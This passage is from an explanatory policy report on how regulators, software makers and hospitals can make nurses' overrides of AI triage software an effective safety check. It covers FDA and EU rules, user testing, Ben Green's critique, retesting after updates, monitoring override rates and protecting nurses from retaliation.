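But the FDA's test concerns what the maker intends and discloses. Suppose a company sells advisory software that clearly explains every recommendation, and a hospital orders its staff to follow the software unless a doctor objects. The software would probably remain exempt because the maker's intention hasn't changed and clinicians can still review the explanation, even though nobody can freely act on that review. The FDA guidance, which isn't binding, doesn't mention penalties for clinicians who override.

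Both the FDA and the AI Act warn about automation bias, which the FDA divides into following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. When a nurse overlooks a sick patient because the screen shows a 4, *c* falls. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance discusses the opposite mistake, dismissing a correct alarm, which causes most of the problems at hospital A.

### Override as a risk control

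Safety engineers treat an override as a risk control, a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. The maker of a medical device lists the ways the device could hurt someone, estimates how likely each one is, adds controls, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under European device law, manufacturers should control risks in order of priority, first by making the design itself as safe as possible, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and finally by giving users warnings and training. An override button is a protective measure, but it works only if somebody presses it. A line in the manual telling nurses to use clinical judgment is only a warning. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) likewise expects manufacturers to address risks during design and development, and not only through organisational measures.

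A maker can make a program look much safer by assuming that nurses will catch its mistakes. If the program misses 100 of 1,000 urgent patients and the maker assumes that nurses catch 90% of them, only 10 patients remain at risk. If nurses catch 30%, as at hospital A, 70 patients remain at risk.

Even a maker with good data on nurses can underestimate how many urgent patients both the nurse and the program will miss. Suppose the program misses 10% of urgent patients and nurses working without software miss 20%. Both will miss the same patient in 2% of urgent cases only if they fail independently, and they often don't. A patient with normal vital signs and a vague complaint is hard for either to recognise as urgent, and a reassuring number on the screen makes the nurse less likely to look again. If nurses miss 60% of the urgent patients whom the program misses, 6% of all urgent patients get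 past both.

When chemical plant engineers calculate the risk of an accident, they commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by no more than a factor of ten. They assume a reduction that large only if the operator has enough time, a clear alarm, and training in what to do. By the same standard, a triage program's maker could never assume a *c* above 0.9, and would need good evidence to assume a value close to that.

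The maker of a triage program also needs evidence that nurses have the time and training to question its scores. A nurse with three minutes and a full waiting room may not question a plausible score, and at the hospital in Timișoara only about a fifth of nurses had received formal training on any of its AI tools. The maker must also show that nurses can override the program without being penalized. If nurses notice 60% of the misses but half of those who notice are afraid to act, *c* falls to 0.30, and improving the menu will not raise it.

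Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains that the hospital must make sure the people who oversee the software have the competence, training and authority to do it. A maker that relies on overrides therefore depends on its customers' personnel policies, which are largely outside its control. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a consultancy's summary of the European guidance, lists "authority to intervene or override" among the points makers should add to their existing work on usability and training.

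### What user tests must show

In an ordinary usability test, people like the eventual users perform the most safety-critical tasks in realistic conditions. The FDA's general guidance suggests testing at least 15 people from each user group. Fifteen is enough to find a badly placed button. If one nurse in five couldn't find the override menu, a test with 15 nurses would have only about a 4% chance of missing the problem.

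The same test would reveal little about *d* and *c*. To measure *c*, researchers have to watch nurses deal with patients the program has missed, and such patients are rare. If one patient in ten is urgent and the program misses one urgent patient in ten, researchers would need about 5,000 patients to observe 50 misses. If nurses caught 30 of the 50, the true value of *c* could still be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.74.

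A simulation is fairer if it keeps the program's mistakes as rare as they are in practice. For example, 50 nurses could each assess 100 patients, one of whom the program has missed. They should work at the pace of a busy shift, with interruptions. Filling the simulation with mistakes could save researchers time, but nurses who see the program fail in half the cases will soon stop trusting it and will catch more mistakes than they would at work.

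Fear of discipline is hard to simulate in a test. Nurses who volunteer know that nobody will punish them for disagreeing with the software, so their results apply best to hospitals that don't punish overrides. A manufacturer that uses those results to estimate risk at every hospital assumes that every hospital protects its staff from retaliation.

The maker therefore also needs results from hospitals with different rules on overriding the software. A pilot in which nurses enter their own triage level first would show how often they change it to match the software's, and nurses could explain why in an anonymous survey. This would cost far more than a usability test, and a regulator could reasonably require it only for software whose approval depends on nurses catching its mistakes.

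### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, doubts that requiring human oversight makes people safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

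In triage, a company whose program misses three urgent patients in ten might win approval by pointing out that a nurse always makes the final decision. The nurse would then take the blame for whatever the program missed. Others have raised similar worries about the European rules. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the Act for relying on oversight without evidence that it works.

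The usual reply is that an imperfect check is better than none. If nurses at hospital B could not override the program, all 100 of its misses per 1,000 urgent patients would stand, instead of 40. The Canadian and Taiwanese triage studies suggest that nurses can improve on older, rule-based programs, so the evidence for overrides is better than a hospital might expect from Green's critique.

There are good reasons to let nurses override a program's output, but their ability to do so doesn't justify approving a bad program. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm. He doesn't propose removing people from these decisions.

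A regulator could accept both arguments by requiring an override function in every triage program but counting it toward approval only if its benefit had been measured. A program that was safe enough without overrides could be sold. A weaker one could still win approval if tests with real nurses showed that the nurses caught enough of its mistakes and dismissed few of its correct alarms. The rival program with 80% sensitivity might be approved this way, but promising "a human in the loop" without such tests would not be enough.

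### When to test again

Approval is based on figures that can change after the software goes on sale. Under MDCG's guidance, makers should review a device's risks throughout its life, including with data from hospitals. The table lists three events that could make the original test results outdated.

| Event | What may have changed | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | *S*, *d* and *c* | Run it on stored cases, and repeat the user test if the screen or the kinds of mistakes have changed |
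| New override policy at a hospital | *d* and *c* | Compare blinded reviews from before and after the change |
| Sharp change in override rates | Possibly any of them | Look for the cause, then test whatever it affects |

An update can make joint decisions worse even if it improves the software. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in a 2019 paper that users learn when a system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose the program's sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%, but its remaining mistakes involve patients for whom hospital B's nurses have learned to trust it. If the share of the program's misses that nurses catch (*c*) falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and the share of its correct urgent ratings that they override (*d*) stays at 0.05, the share of urgent patients that the nurses and program together detect falls from 91.5% to just under 90%.

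Regulators already have rules for changes to the product. In the EU, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the maker planned the change and the original assessment covered it. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance. Such a plan avoids a full review of every small update, but it should cover tests with users as well as the software's accuracy. A maker might put off improving an old program, because the AI Act mostly exempts systems sold before its deadlines until their design changes significantly.

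California will require some of this information from January 1, 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes SB 503, under which developers must give hospitals documents on how they evaluated their clinical software and how hospitals should monitor it. They must provide these again after material updates. The law mainly addresses bias and doesn't require figures on how well clinicians and software perform together, but a hospital could request those from the developer at the same time.

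A change in override policy is easier to miss. If hospital B starts to require the charge nurse's approval for every override, the program stays the same and its maker may never hear about the change, even though detection could fall from 91.5% towards the 88.7% in the third row of the first table. European law requires hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, tell the maker about risks, and stop using a system that may be dangerous. The duty to tell the maker would be more useful if the maker's instructions listed a change in override policy as something to report.

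England's health service has a better way to catch such changes. Under its safety standards for health software, the organisation that uses a program, as well as its maker, should record hazards and the measures that control them. If a hospital has listed nurses' overrides as a control, it should reassess the risk before it makes overriding harder.

Override rates are easy to monitor. A department with 150 patients a day sees about 4,500 a month. If nurses usually override 8% of recommendations, chance alone would rarely move the monthly rate outside the range of 6.8% to 9.2%. In practice this range should be somewhat wider, because nurses differ and the roster changes.

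A stable override rate can hide a serious fall in detection. Among 1,000 urgent patients, hospital B's nurses dismiss 45 correct alarms and catch 60 misses, for a total of 105 overrides. If they later dismissed 90 correct alarms and caught only 15 misses, the log would still contain 105 overrides, but detection would have fallen from 91.5% to 82.5%. The hospital should therefore repeat its blinded review of a random sample at fixed intervals, even when the override rate hasn't changed.

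### Whether certifiers examine retaliation

It is unclear whether any certification scheme yet checks that a hospital doesn't punish staff for overrides. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance addresses this, and American certification of health record software covers what a program can do and record. The Joint Commission has long required the hospitals it accredits to let staff report safety concerns to it without retaliation. An accreditor can therefore set rules about how employers treat staff, but this rule doesn't cover overrides, because they are not reports to the Joint Commission.

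Accreditors are better suited than product regulators to check whether staff can override a system without retaliation, because they already visit hospitals and interview staff. An inspector could read the override policy, ask nurses in private whether they believe it, and check whether those who overrode most often later got worse schedules or reviews. That last check would require the nurses' identities, so the hospital's gatekeeper would have to be involved.

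Such a standard would face the same objection as AB 2575. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, feared that the bill's original wording could shield employees from professional accountability. An accreditor could avoid this problem by asking hospitals to protect reasonable overrides and have independent clinicians review doubtful ones. A software maker could then rely more confidently on nurses to override its output when needed at accredited hospitals, and recommend against using the software at hospitals whose protections nobody had checked.
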